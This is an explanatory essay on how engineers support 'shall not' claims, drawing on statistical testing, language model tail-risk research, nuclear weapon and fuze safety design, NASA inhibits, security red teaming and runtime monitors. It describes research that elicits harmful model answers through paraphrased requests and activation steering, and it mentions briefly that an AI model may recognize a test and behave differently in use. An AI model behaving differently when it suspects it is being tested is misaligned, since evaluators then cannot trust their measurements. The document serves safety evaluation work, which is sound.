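A weak oracle has a similar effect. If it catches only a share s of violations, a clean result limits only the rate of violations it can detect, and the bound on all violations rises to about 3/(ns). With an oracle that catches one in ten violations, 3,000 clean runs cannot rule out a violation rate of 1%. Testers seldom know s, because estimating it requires a set of violations already identified by other means.

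The fielded system may also differ from the tested one. Strictly speaking, each software update restarts the count unless engineers can show that the change has no bearing on the prohibition. A program that takes a new AI model every 30 days would have to run 100,000 tests a day to support a rate of one in a million for each model. Settings can also affect the results. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. They observed no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. An AI model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in use, even if no one changes its software or settings.

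### Between the test points

Engineers have long needed far fewer than 3,000 tests of a bridge or an airframe because most physical responses change gradually. If a beam holds 10 tons and 20 tons, it will also hold 15, so two tests cover every load in between. Engineers usually understand the physics well enough to know where to look for exceptions, such as resonance and buckling.

Software offers no such assurance. A program makes discrete decisions, so a tiny change in an input can cause it to run different code. Suppose a programmer writes one rule for targets closer than 3,000 meters and another for targets farther away, but forgets the case of exactly 3,000. The program passes tests at 2,999 and 3,001 meters but fails at 3,000.

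A language model's behavior can change just as sharply with the wording of a question, even though the model has no explicit rule about wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another AI model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how likely several small models were to give a harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability was about one in a million when the request was "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" It was 19% for the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful answer, "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" A tester who tried the original wording 3,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers, and that result would not have revealed the risk from the paraphrase.

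### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian statistician would argue that engineers' knowledge of how they built the gun should count as evidence too. The assessor uses that knowledge to set a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible violation rates, and updates it as test results arrive. If the design evidence is as persuasive as 2,000 clean runs, about 1,000 actual clean runs are enough to lower the bound on the violation rate to 0.1%.

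Saving 2,000 runs makes no difference when the target requires 3 billion, so at that level the design evidence has to be much stronger. Suppose an engineer's analysis concludes that violations are impossible, and the engineer is 99% sure that the analysis is right. If it is wrong, the violation rate has some unknown value. After n clean runs, the most worrying value is about 1/n. A much higher rate would probably have produced a violation during the test, and a much lower one would do less harm afterwards. In that worst case, the chance of a violation on the next run is about

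0.01 × 0.37 / n

where 0.01 is the engineer's doubt and 0.37 is the chance that a fault with a rate of 1/n escapes n runs. After 3,000 clean runs, this comes to roughly one in a million. Counting each hour as a run, the engineer would reach 10⁻⁹ after about 3.7 million clean hours, or some 420 years on one unit. A thousand units could finish in five months. (This is an average over the engineer's doubt and not a 95% bound, so the comparison with 342,000 years is rough.)

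This reply greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but nearly all of the reduction comes from the engineer being 99% sure. An engineer who is only 90% sure needs about ten times as many runs. The clean runs also do little to reduce the engineer's doubt. If the analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in 100,000, then 3,000 runs would still be clean 97% of the time, but a million uses would almost certainly include a violation. The engineer can't rule this out, and should still allow nearly a 1% chance that the gun will break the prohibition in its next million uses, which may be the more relevant number for a buyer who asked for "never".

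Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that assessors should treat such doubts formally. Assessors can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty, and expert judgment will probably remain an important part of the case, so the buyer needs to ask what the expert's confidence is based on. A physical barrier in a weapon's firing circuit may justify a good deal of confidence, because engineers can analyze how it works and how it could fail.

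For language models, the available evidence gives an assessor little reason to start from the belief that the violation rate is zero. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

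### Estimating rare violations in language models

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling. They first make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it toward harmful answers. They draw k answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model is to produce it:

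estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model rates answer xᵢ as harmful and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the unsafe copy's probability of giving it. If half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of them, the estimated rate is one in 10,000.

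In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about that size, and the method generally matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It also worked for hallucination, though only on 20 leading questions. The method doesn't give an upper bound on the violation rate. Its estimates are right on average, but if the unsafe copy seldom produces some kind of violation that the original commits, a finite sample will usually give too low a figure. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers acknowledge that a judge model can miss harmful behavior.

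A rate for one prompt says little about prompts that nobody has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed this by measuring each test prompt's probability p of producing a forbidden output, even when p was far too small to show up in a single answer. They converted each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts needed, on average, to find one that high. A straight line through these points, extended to the right, forecasts the worst prompt in a much larger set.

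The team, mostly from Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The method can warn a developer of violations before anyone has observed one, but its forecasts are too low too often to serve as an upper bound. It also assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, which is the operational profile assumption again.

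Buyers often can't see inside a commercial model, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behavior using only prompts and answers. The researchers use a second, open model to define a random distribution of prompts, then move toward the worst behavior in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the most severe results and generating similar ones. If they keep the worst tenth at each stage, behavior that becomes typical after five stages has a probability of about 10⁻⁵. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long output. These probabilities can be used to compare models, but they refer to artificial prompts. The researchers warn against reading them as rates in deployment, and they don't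 set an upper bound on what users will encounter.

### Proofs about one prompt at a time

Other researchers prove bounds instead of estimating rates. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The probability of each answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. Since they may miss some, the total is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer.

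In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for software packages to hack a neighbor's Wi-Fi. Ordinary sampling found no violations, which was consistent with any violation rate from zero to about 9%. With the same computing budget, a tree search proved that the rate was at least 4 × 10⁻⁸ at one setting. This refutes "never" for that prompt without sampling the roughly 25 million answers it might take to see a violation. The tree search gives no upper bound on the violation rate, so it can't show that violations are rare.

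*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does give an upper bound on the chance of a violation. Its program explores the same kind of tree, always expanding the most likely unfinished answer, and tracks how much probability belongs to compliant answers, violations and unfinished answers. If compliant answers account for 90% of the probability, violations for 3% and unfinished answers for 7%, the chance of a violation is between 3% and 10%, with no sampling error.

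Researchers tested five models for toxic text, insecure code and leaks of private data, with 300 prompts for each task, most of them adversarial. They counted a prompt as safe if they could prove that the model had at least a 90% chance of giving a compliant answer. For toxic text, Qwen3-4B was provably safe on 142 prompts and provably unsafe on 54, and the other 104 were undecided. On average, its chance of giving a toxic answer was between about 9% and 32%.

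Those upper bounds are sound, but they are far from "never" and apply only to answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. The tree grows so quickly that longer answers leave more of the probability unresolved. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so a defense program buying a closed model would have to rely on the vendor to run the analysis. The guarantee covers only what the oracle flags, and for toxicity the oracle was a classifier with a cutoff score.

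Testers also need to extend a bound for one prompt to a whole mission. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. The program draws independent examples from that distribution and calculates a confidence interval. In one test, Qwen2-VL, a model that interprets images, was shown driving scenes and asked whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. Based on 200 scenes in each kind of weather, the model answered correctly 78% to 88% of the time at noon in clear weather, but only 3% to 10% of the time in heavy rain. These 95% confidence intervals give upper and lower bounds on the error rate, but only for the scenes the tester described. A tester who described only clear weather at noon would have obtained a valid upper bound of 22% on wrong answers, even though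 the model gets at least 90% wrong in heavy rain.

Chaudhary and colleagues also used their language with BEAVER to test for leaks of private email addresses. When they sampled one answer to each prompt, Qwen3-4B appeared to withhold the address 94% to 99% of the time. The average fell to between 52% and 76% when they used BEAVER to bound the probability of a leak across all possible answers, so the chance of a leak could be as high as 48%. Each of the ten tests used 50 prompts. Even if BEAVER had proved a leak impossible on all 50, leaks would still have been possible on up to 5.8% of the prompts in that distribution, according to the zero-violation formula.

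## How do weapon safety engineers support a "shall not" claim?

Weapon safety engineers add parts that block the forbidden event, then verify that those parts are present and work. For a radio that shall not transmit on silent, engineers could fit a switch that cuts power to the transmitter whenever the operator selects silent. An inspector can find the switch in the drawings, and a technician can measure whether it opens. If the transmitter has no other source of power, the radio can't transmit on silent whatever its software does, so nobody has to test it in every condition it may meet.

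The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) reproduces four of the Pentagon's basic rules for nuclear weapons, one of which calls for "positive measures to prevent" inadvertent arming, launch or release. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that positive measures are features designers include specifically to keep a weapon from arming or firing. Although a contractor can't guarantee that these events will never happen, it can deliver features that an inspector can check.

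### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders its use, and must never go off otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because any switch that can stop an accidental detonation can also fail and stop an intended one. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the national laboratory where Weaver works, wanted to give missile warheads an additional switch that would close only when it sensed flight conditions. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

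In the earliest weapons, crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Designers later sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon and relied on switches to keep electricity from the detonators. A 28-volt signal from the aircraft operated many of those switches, and in a crash, loose wires could supply the same voltage.

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. A Sandia engineer later wrote that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. Inspectors had found that shorted wires or human error had put the same kind of switch in the wrong position on other flights.

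Officials also had to decide how small a risk they would accept. According to Weaver, an early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. In 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, issued much stricter limits, which are essentially still in force. They apply until the weapon receives its prearm signal, which it needs before it can arm. In normal storage and operation, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation shall not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a lightning strike, it shall not exceed one in a million per accident. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012)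 defines a detonation as a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

The Walske criteria replace an open-ended prohibition with numerical limits, but those limits are far too low to verify by testing. Wolfgang counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents in US history, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. If these were 32 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 9% per accident, roughly 90,000 times the one-in-a-million limit. Even that bound is too low, because some of the weapons had no core in place. Wolfgang estimates that verifying the limit with weapons built for testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than factories would ever produce for the weapons themselves. At 95% confidence, it would take about 3 million.

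### A steel lock and an ice cream bar

Around the time of Walske's letter, a safety group at Sandia began studying how components behave in accidents. Its engineers found that circuit boards could melt and short-circuit, impacts could force switches closed, and wires on opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. They displayed the damaged parts in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting defense officials. Accidents also combined hazards in ways that designers had not expected. In 1964, a bomber caught fire after an accident on an icy runway, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat.

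Because no list of accidents would ever be complete, the engineers based their designs on three principles that don't depend on one.

Isolation means surrounding the parts that could start a detonation with barriers that keep out electricity and other energy. An authorized signal still has to get in, so designers also rely on incompatibility, which means choosing a signal that nothing in an accident could imitate. They avoid 440-volt three-phase power, for example, because commercial supplies provide it. A mechanical switch called a strong link admits the arming signals only after it receives a complex pattern. The weapon doesn't store that pattern, so the crew has to supply it during arming. If the strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position.

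Even a strong link will fail in a hot enough fire, so designers also rely on inoperability. They include a weak link, a part the weapon cannot detonate without, which heat destroys well before the strong link fails. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar in the same fire.

This arrangement covers fires that nobody has tested. Let T_w be the temperature at which the weak link fails for good and T_s the higher temperature at which the strong link might fail. If both parts are at temperature T, then

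T < T_s ⇒ the strong link still blocks the signal

T ≥ T_s ⇒ T > T_w, so the weapon can no longer detonate

The signal cannot get through to a working weapon at any temperature. Like Lamport's proof about the buffer, this argument covers every case without listing them all, and testers need to establish only two temperatures.

Real fires may heat one side of a warhead first, so engineers must also show that the weak link fails earlier in time, which Wolfgang calls winning the "thermal race". They simulate many kinds of accident on computers and check the simulations with physical tests. The remaining doubt is about heat flow and materials, which engineers can measure.

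Adoption took decades. Weaver reports that only half of the weapons in the US stockpile had these features in 1990, because refitting older weapons was expensive and the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to do it.

### Three barriers at one in a thousand

Wolfgang's simplified warhead has an ordinary safety switch and two strong links, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing to block a signal. In normal storage, all three protect the weapon. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is

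10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

Engineers assume that the ordinary switch gives no protection in an accident, so they rely on the two strong links, which together limit the probability of a nuclear detonation to 10⁻⁶. Of the two Walske limits, this is the one for accidents.

Multiplying the barriers' failure rates greatly reduces the testing needed. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of 10⁻³ for one barrier, so about 9,000 trials cover all three. Supporting a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ directly would take about 3 billion trials. But the multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently.

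Suppose that 1% of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that disables all three at once, such as a faulty batch of material. The chance that all three fail is then

(0.01 × 10⁻³) + (0.99 × 10⁻³)³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is 10,000 times higher than before. With only two barriers, the figure would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the third barrier now adds almost nothing. To keep the contribution of shared causes to 10⁻⁹, no more than one failure in a million could have a shared cause. Nobody can measure such a small share. A barrier that fails once in 1,000 trials would need a billion trials to produce a million failures.

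Weaver acknowledges that engineers may multiply the barriers' failure probabilities only if their failure modes are independent, and that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several versions of a program side by side. Engineers who build physical barriers can answer it better than programmers can, because they can make each barrier work on a different principle and then look for causes of failure that the barriers still share. Fire is an obvious shared cause because it softens both strong links, and the weak link is included to guard against it.

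Other shared causes are harder to foresee. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, lists surprises from his 40 years of experience, including certified components that failed because someone had marked them "pass". An inspector would mark every component that passed, so the same fault could affect two supposedly independent barriers.

### Fuzes

Fuzes, which are far more common than nuclear weapons, keep a shell, bomb or missile warhead safe until launch and set it off at the target. US designers follow a standard called MIL-STD-1316. Janow (2012), then chair of the Army's Fuze Safety Review Board, presented the rules for a coming revision in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features and be unable to arm until it senses conditions that occur during and after launch. In an artillery shell, for example, one feature might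 respond to the acceleration in the barrel and another to the shell's spin. Falling off a truck would jolt the shell but not spin it thousands of times a minute.

The standard also sets maximum failure rates. The table shows the limits that an earlier edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, set for munitions fired from a tube. Arming means the fuze becomes able to set off the munition, and functioning means it does so.

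| Phase | Failure to prevent arming | Failure to prevent functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Revision F has replaced that edition, and *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) validated Revision F. Redington, an Army fuze engineer, lists the same limits in his 2024 talk.

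Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, engineers had to verify the rates only "to the extent practical" by test and analysis. Much of the analysis takes the form of a fault tree, a diagram that works out which combinations of failures could cause the forbidden event. If the event requires both A and B, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either is enough, and they are independent, the probability is

P = A + B − AB

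Redington warns that analysts often calculate the chance of A or B by just adding their probabilities. The error is small when both probabilities are small, but the same method gives a 150% chance of at least one head in three coin tosses. He also says that a calculation relying on probabilities below 10⁻¹² misses the point of the analysis, which is mainly to show that no single failure can arm or fire the munition. A reviewer can check that from the structure of the diagram even if the probabilities are rough guesses.

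Fault trees also let engineers avoid having to trust software. Redington advises analysts to assume that software fails 100% of the time if a reliable barrier stands between it and the explosive. If the barrier fails once in a million times, the chance of an unwanted detonation is

1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Bugs in the software wouldn't change this result, so engineers can support the prohibition without verifying the software. But they do have to verify the barrier and show that the software can't open it. Janow's rules therefore include "subverted safety testing", in which testers deliberately defeat a safety feature to find out whether the remaining ones still hold.

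### Testing with margin

Many munitions contain a small explosive charge that an electric current sets off. A nearby radio or radar can induce a current in the wiring, so designers have to support the claim that radio energy shall not fire the charge. The possible conditions include every transmitter, distance and angle. But they all affect the charge in the same way, through the energy that reaches it, and adding energy never makes it less likely to fire. If P(s) is the chance of firing at exposure s, then

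P(s) ≤ P(s₀) for every s ≤ s₀

A test at an exposure above the worst case therefore covers every weaker exposure too.

Engineers first need to know how much energy the charge can withstand. Janow defines its no-fire threshold as the exposure at which it has a 0.001 probability of firing, with 95% confidence. The program must demonstrate a minimum margin between that threshold and the strongest exposure that electrical or electromagnetic interference could cause, and a review authority must accept the result. For example, if the threshold is a current of 1 ampere and the strongest current that testers can induce is 0.1 ampere, the interference produces only 1% of the heat that the charge can withstand, because the heat in a wire rises with the square of the current. This physical relationship, rather than the number of tests without a firing, is the reason to expect a probability of firing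 far below 0.001.

The margin works only for quantities whose increase always moves the response in the same direction. A stronger radio field at the same frequency induces more current, but a higher frequency may induce more or less, because a wire picks up some frequencies much better than others. So testers have to search across frequencies and cable layouts to find the worst case. If they miss a resonance that multiplies the current by 20, a tenfold margin won't be enough.

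Similar reasoning applies to voltage. If a munition contains more than 500 volts, its designers must show that certain kinds of initiator are insensitive to every voltage up to the highest one present, except the firing voltage. Software rarely allows such a test because there is usually no single quantity that testers can increase to make all of a program's faults more likely.

### Functions that must not work

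NASA engineers apply similar methods to spacecraft. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis* distinguishes must-work functions from must-not-work functions, and the same function can be both. A spacecraft has to unfold its solar panels in orbit, but must not unfold them while they are still inside the rocket's nose cone. Engineers prevent early unfolding with inhibits, which are physical or logical barriers that must be removed before a hazardous function can occur. A spacecraft that must remain safe after any one failure needs two independent inhibits, and one that must remain safe after any two failures needs three.

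Software can defeat this arrangement, because a single stored script can remove every inhibit at once. In NASA's worked example, two electronic switches keep power from the motor that unfolds the panels. An analyst lists each command that can close either switch, then finds every script that issues those commands and everything that can trigger each script. One script runs 30 seconds after at least two of three sensor wires indicate that the nose cone has separated. The power unit still rejects the script's commands unless the spacecraft is in the right operating state.

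The analyst also traces the signals from the three wires. Two of them pass through the same converter, which a single electrical fault could disable. The hazard report had claimed three independent sensors, so the engineers have to change either the design or the report. An ordinary test of the solar panels would probably not have exposed the problem, because all three sensors work as long as the converter does. Later in the example, the engineers add two new hazardous commands, and the analyst has to check the stored scripts again.

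NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* prohibits any single software event or action from initiating an identified hazard, and requires at least two independent operator actions to override a software function. A reviewer can check a design against both rules.

### Looking for functions that nobody asked for

When software controls the safety features, engineers can't assume it has failed and rely on the rest of the design for safety. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, sets out a method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. The department expects engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise minimize the risk, in software as well as hardware. Engineers also assign each software function a level of rigor, which determines how much it is analyzed and tested, based on how severe an accident could be and how much control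 the software has over it. Under a similar distinction at NASA, a software control backed by two mechanical ones usually doesn't need rigorous analysis, but software that controls several inhibits against the same hazard needs closer examination. A level of rigor describes how hard engineers have looked for faults, but it doesn't measure how often the system violates a prohibition.

The Air Force uses a more demanding method, called nuclear safety cross-check analysis, for some nuclear weapon software. Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed tools for the work, gives the example of a missile that shall not launch without authorization codes. In ordinary verification, a tester enters the codes and confirms that the missile launches. Cross-check analysts must verify that there is no way to launch it without the codes, a kind of requirement that engineers conventionally call untestable.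 An organization independent of the developer checks that safety-critical functions work correctly and searches the program for unintended functions that could violate nuclear safety.

Analysts can carry out such a search because they know what they are looking for. The Department of the Air Force applies its criteria to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorize, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon. Analysts can start from those few functions and work backward through the code to find everything that could trigger them. The Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reported that a revision of the manual was under way and would probably be published later in 2025.

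In *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, Epifanovskaya (2022) doubts that standard methods can keep up as weapons become more digital. She argues that testing cannot show that software meets the Walske criteria, because even a small program has too many possible states to test. In her view, designers should write programs that engineers can analyze mathematically. A model checker can then search a model of the program for any state that violates a safety condition.

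The case against relying on testing is convincing, but a proof about a program assumes that the processor runs it as written, and a processor in a burning warhead may not. Mathematical analysis can show that the software will never send the arming pattern by mistake, but the weapon still needs a strong link in case damaged circuits send signals that the software did not command.

These methods also depend on someone having identified the forbidden event. Jahanian (2025), in *What was Said, What was not Said*, examines the automatic safety systems that shut down industrial plants when something goes wrong. In his experience, their specifications rarely contain prohibitions. An engineer will usually write that a valve must receive a close command when tank pressure exceeds 98 bar, but is much less likely to write that no reset command should energize a relay while a pump is in emergency shutdown.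 Verification compares the system with its specification, so nobody checks a prohibition that was never written down. INCOSE's advice to avoid "not" could make such gaps more common, unless writers find a positive statement that covers the same danger.

When it isn't practical to write down every prohibition, Jahanian recommends inspecting the program itself. He describes a method called failure mode reasoning, which traces how faulty inputs or settings could lead to unwanted outputs. Engineers can also connect the system to software that generates and runs test cases automatically. He says both approaches have uncovered failures that specifications missed, though he gives no figures. Both often require custom tools, and someone still has to decide whether the unexpected behavior they find is dangerous.

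### When a barrier can do the job

Barriers work best against a physical event that can happen in only a few ways. A detonator needs energy, and engineers can trace every route energy could take to reach it. The barrier also has to be much simpler than the system behind it. A strong link responds to one pattern and a weak link melts, so engineers can test and analyze them far more thoroughly than a warhead's electronics or a missile's software.

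The anti-drone gun meets these conditions for one prohibition but not for another. To support "shall not fire without a command", engineers can put a switch in the firing circuit that only the operator can close. If the circuit has no other source of power, the targeting software can't fire the gun by itself. But the switch doesn't support "shall not fire on friendly aircraft", because the operator may close it when the software has mistaken a friendly helicopter for a drone. The firing current is the same whichever the target is, so a barrier that blocked only the wrong shots would have to tell helicopters from drones. It would then need sensors and software about as complicated as the gun's own.

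Engineers could fit an anti-drone gun with a steel stop that prevents the barrel from pointing into the corridor that friendly helicopters use. An inspector could verify the stop in minutes, and it would work even if the software labeled every helicopter a drone. However, it would not protect helicopters outside the corridor, and it would prevent the gun from shooting at drones inside it. The buyer would have strong evidence for "shall not fire into the corridor", which is narrower than the original requirement, "shall not fire at friendly helicopters".

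## How does security practice handle "shall not" requirements?

Computer security engineers have to support "shall not" claims against people who deliberately look for weaknesses, whereas weapon safety engineers guard against accidents such as fires. The central requirement in computer security is that nobody shall read, change or block access to information without authorization. Specialists have described this as a negative requirement since at least 1975. They considered it hard to prove because designers would have to show they had anticipated every possible threat.

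Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, compare the goals "Alice can read file x" and "Lucifer cannot read file x". A tester can check Alice's access by asking her to open the file, and if it doesn't open, she will probably complain. Watching Lucifer fail to open it proves much less, because he might change the file's permissions or change who is allowed to change them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 20 Outline* (2018) adds that an intruder might read a backup copy or intercept the file on the network. The designers have to block every route because Lucifer needs only one. If he finds one, he has no reason to tell them, so they don't get the complaints that usually alert designers to a fault.

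### What an adversary changes

The 3/n bound on a violation rate holds only if the test runs match the operational profile. An attacker chooses the inputs, so a low violation rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that the system is secure. Suppose a programmer leaves a maintenance function in a radio, and one 64-bit number unlocks it. Random traffic would contain that number about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ messages, but someone who finds it in the source code can send it on the first try.

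Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, recount a similar case. In 2011, security researchers made a digital version of a song that played perfectly on a PC, but on one car's CD player, extra data in the file overflowed a buffer and let the researchers run their own code in the car. A tester could have played ordinary music for years without discovering the flaw. The same researchers broke into the car through its cell phone link, which took an average of 128 calls.

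Attacks also make failures correlated, because an attack that works on one radio will probably work on every radio with the same software. A buyer who expects one failure per 1,000 radios may lose all 1,000 at once. For the same reason, security engineers can rarely multiply failure probabilities as fuze designers do. Saltzer and Kaashoek still recommend redundant defenses, such as a firewall in front of a network that already protects its messages from end to end, so that an attacker has to find a flaw in each. They say this strategy seems to work in practice but is not guaranteed to.

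### What a failed break-in is worth

In penetration testing, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A red team does the same while acting as an enemy, often with a wider choice of methods. Fuzzing leaves much of the search for flaws to a program that generates inputs. Each method can prove that a flaw exists, because the testers can demonstrate it.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program by giving a red team six weeks to attack several vehicles, with access to their documentation and source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It connected to a quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

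It is harder to interpret an attack that fails. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the system has an exploitable hole, and d the probability that the team would find a hole if there was one. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a hole remains is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

With π at 90% and d at 70%, the clean result lowers the probability of a hole only to about 73%. With a better team and d at 95%, the probability falls to 31%. Nobody knows d, however. A program could estimate it by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds, but the flaws people think to plant may be easier to find than the ones they overlooked.

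The value of d depends on the team's skill, time and access. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe an early Wi-Fi security standard written by a committee whose meetings were open in principle, but whose members had to pay a substantial fee, which apparently kept security researchers away. When those researchers examined the finished standard, they immediately found several problems that earlier reviews had missed, partly because the researchers hadn't taken part. As for time, a red team may have six weeks, while a foreign intelligence service can spend years on a weapon that stays in use for decades.

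Fuzzing's speed makes up for some lack of skill, but a random search can take too long to find a specific value. At a million inputs per second, a fuzzer would need about 72 minutes on average to hit one particular 32-bit number, and nearly 600,000 years to hit the radio's 64-bit maintenance code. A fuzzer that can inspect the program as it runs may be far faster. Fuzzing also needs a test oracle, and the usual one is a crash. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, allowed attackers to extract secret keys without leaving a trace. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes could trigger a flaw like that and report no problem.

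### Proof

Only a proof can establish that a given kind of break-in never happens, and for a long time engineers could prove such things only about very small programs. Fisher and colleagues give the seL4 microkernel as an example of how that has changed. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4's designers proved that its code meets its specification. The proof covers every input, including those an attacker might invent. It rules out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows like the one in the car's CD player, and guarantees that the kernel protects confidentiality and integrity.

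HACMS applied proof to vehicles. In the program's first phase, its researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software, writing much of the new code in a restricted language that prevents common memory errors. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, though it lacked some of the original's navigation functions. The researchers proved that

- the software is memory-safe, so attacks that depend on reading or writing outside the proper area of memory don't work;
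- the quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or that doesn't come from an authenticated sender;
- any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect.

The red team then had another six weeks with the source code and design documents, and could not break in. A penetration testing expert at DARPA called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". That praise came from the agency that paid for the work, but the result is still impressive, because the red team had earlier used similar access to take over the original quadcopter in flight.

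Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, is more reserved. The testers credited the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but vulnerabilities remained when the program ended. The accounts are compatible because Fisher and colleagues describe one quadcopter after the first phase, while Draper Laboratory summarizes all the vehicles at the end.

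The proofs had limits. The program assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. The proof about valid messages applies only to messages that arrive, so it did not cover jamming. According to Draper Laboratory, officials also ruled some of the vulnerabilities out of scope.

Gaps in the specification are harder to notice than stated exclusions. The red team found a replay attack by hand, and later showed that its formal analysis tools could find it too. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again. The copy is well formed and carries valid credentials, so a system can drop every unauthenticated or malformed message and still act on a replayed one. To exclude replays, the specification must also require, for example, that each message carry a number the receiver accepts only once.

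Configuration is another gap, because a proof that seL4 enforces permissions won't protect a secret if an engineer gives the wrong program permission to read it. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can also introduce errors. Researchers have closed much of that gap with CompCert, a compiler they proved preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. So engineers can sometimes replace an assumption with another proof, though this takes more work.

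In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher explains that experts also applied tools developed on the quadcopter to a larger vehicle, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, which only Boeing's engineers could access. DARPA included the helicopter in its tests of the program's software.

### What a monitor can enforce

When a program is too large to prove anything about, or its supplier won't share the code, engineers can run it under a monitor, a separate mechanism that watches each step and halts the program just before it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce.

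His simplest example is a rule that a program shall not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in "no file read yet" and allows messages. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches permanently to "file read" and halts the program if it then tries to send a message. Nobody has to test or understand the program, because the rule holds whatever the program tries to do.

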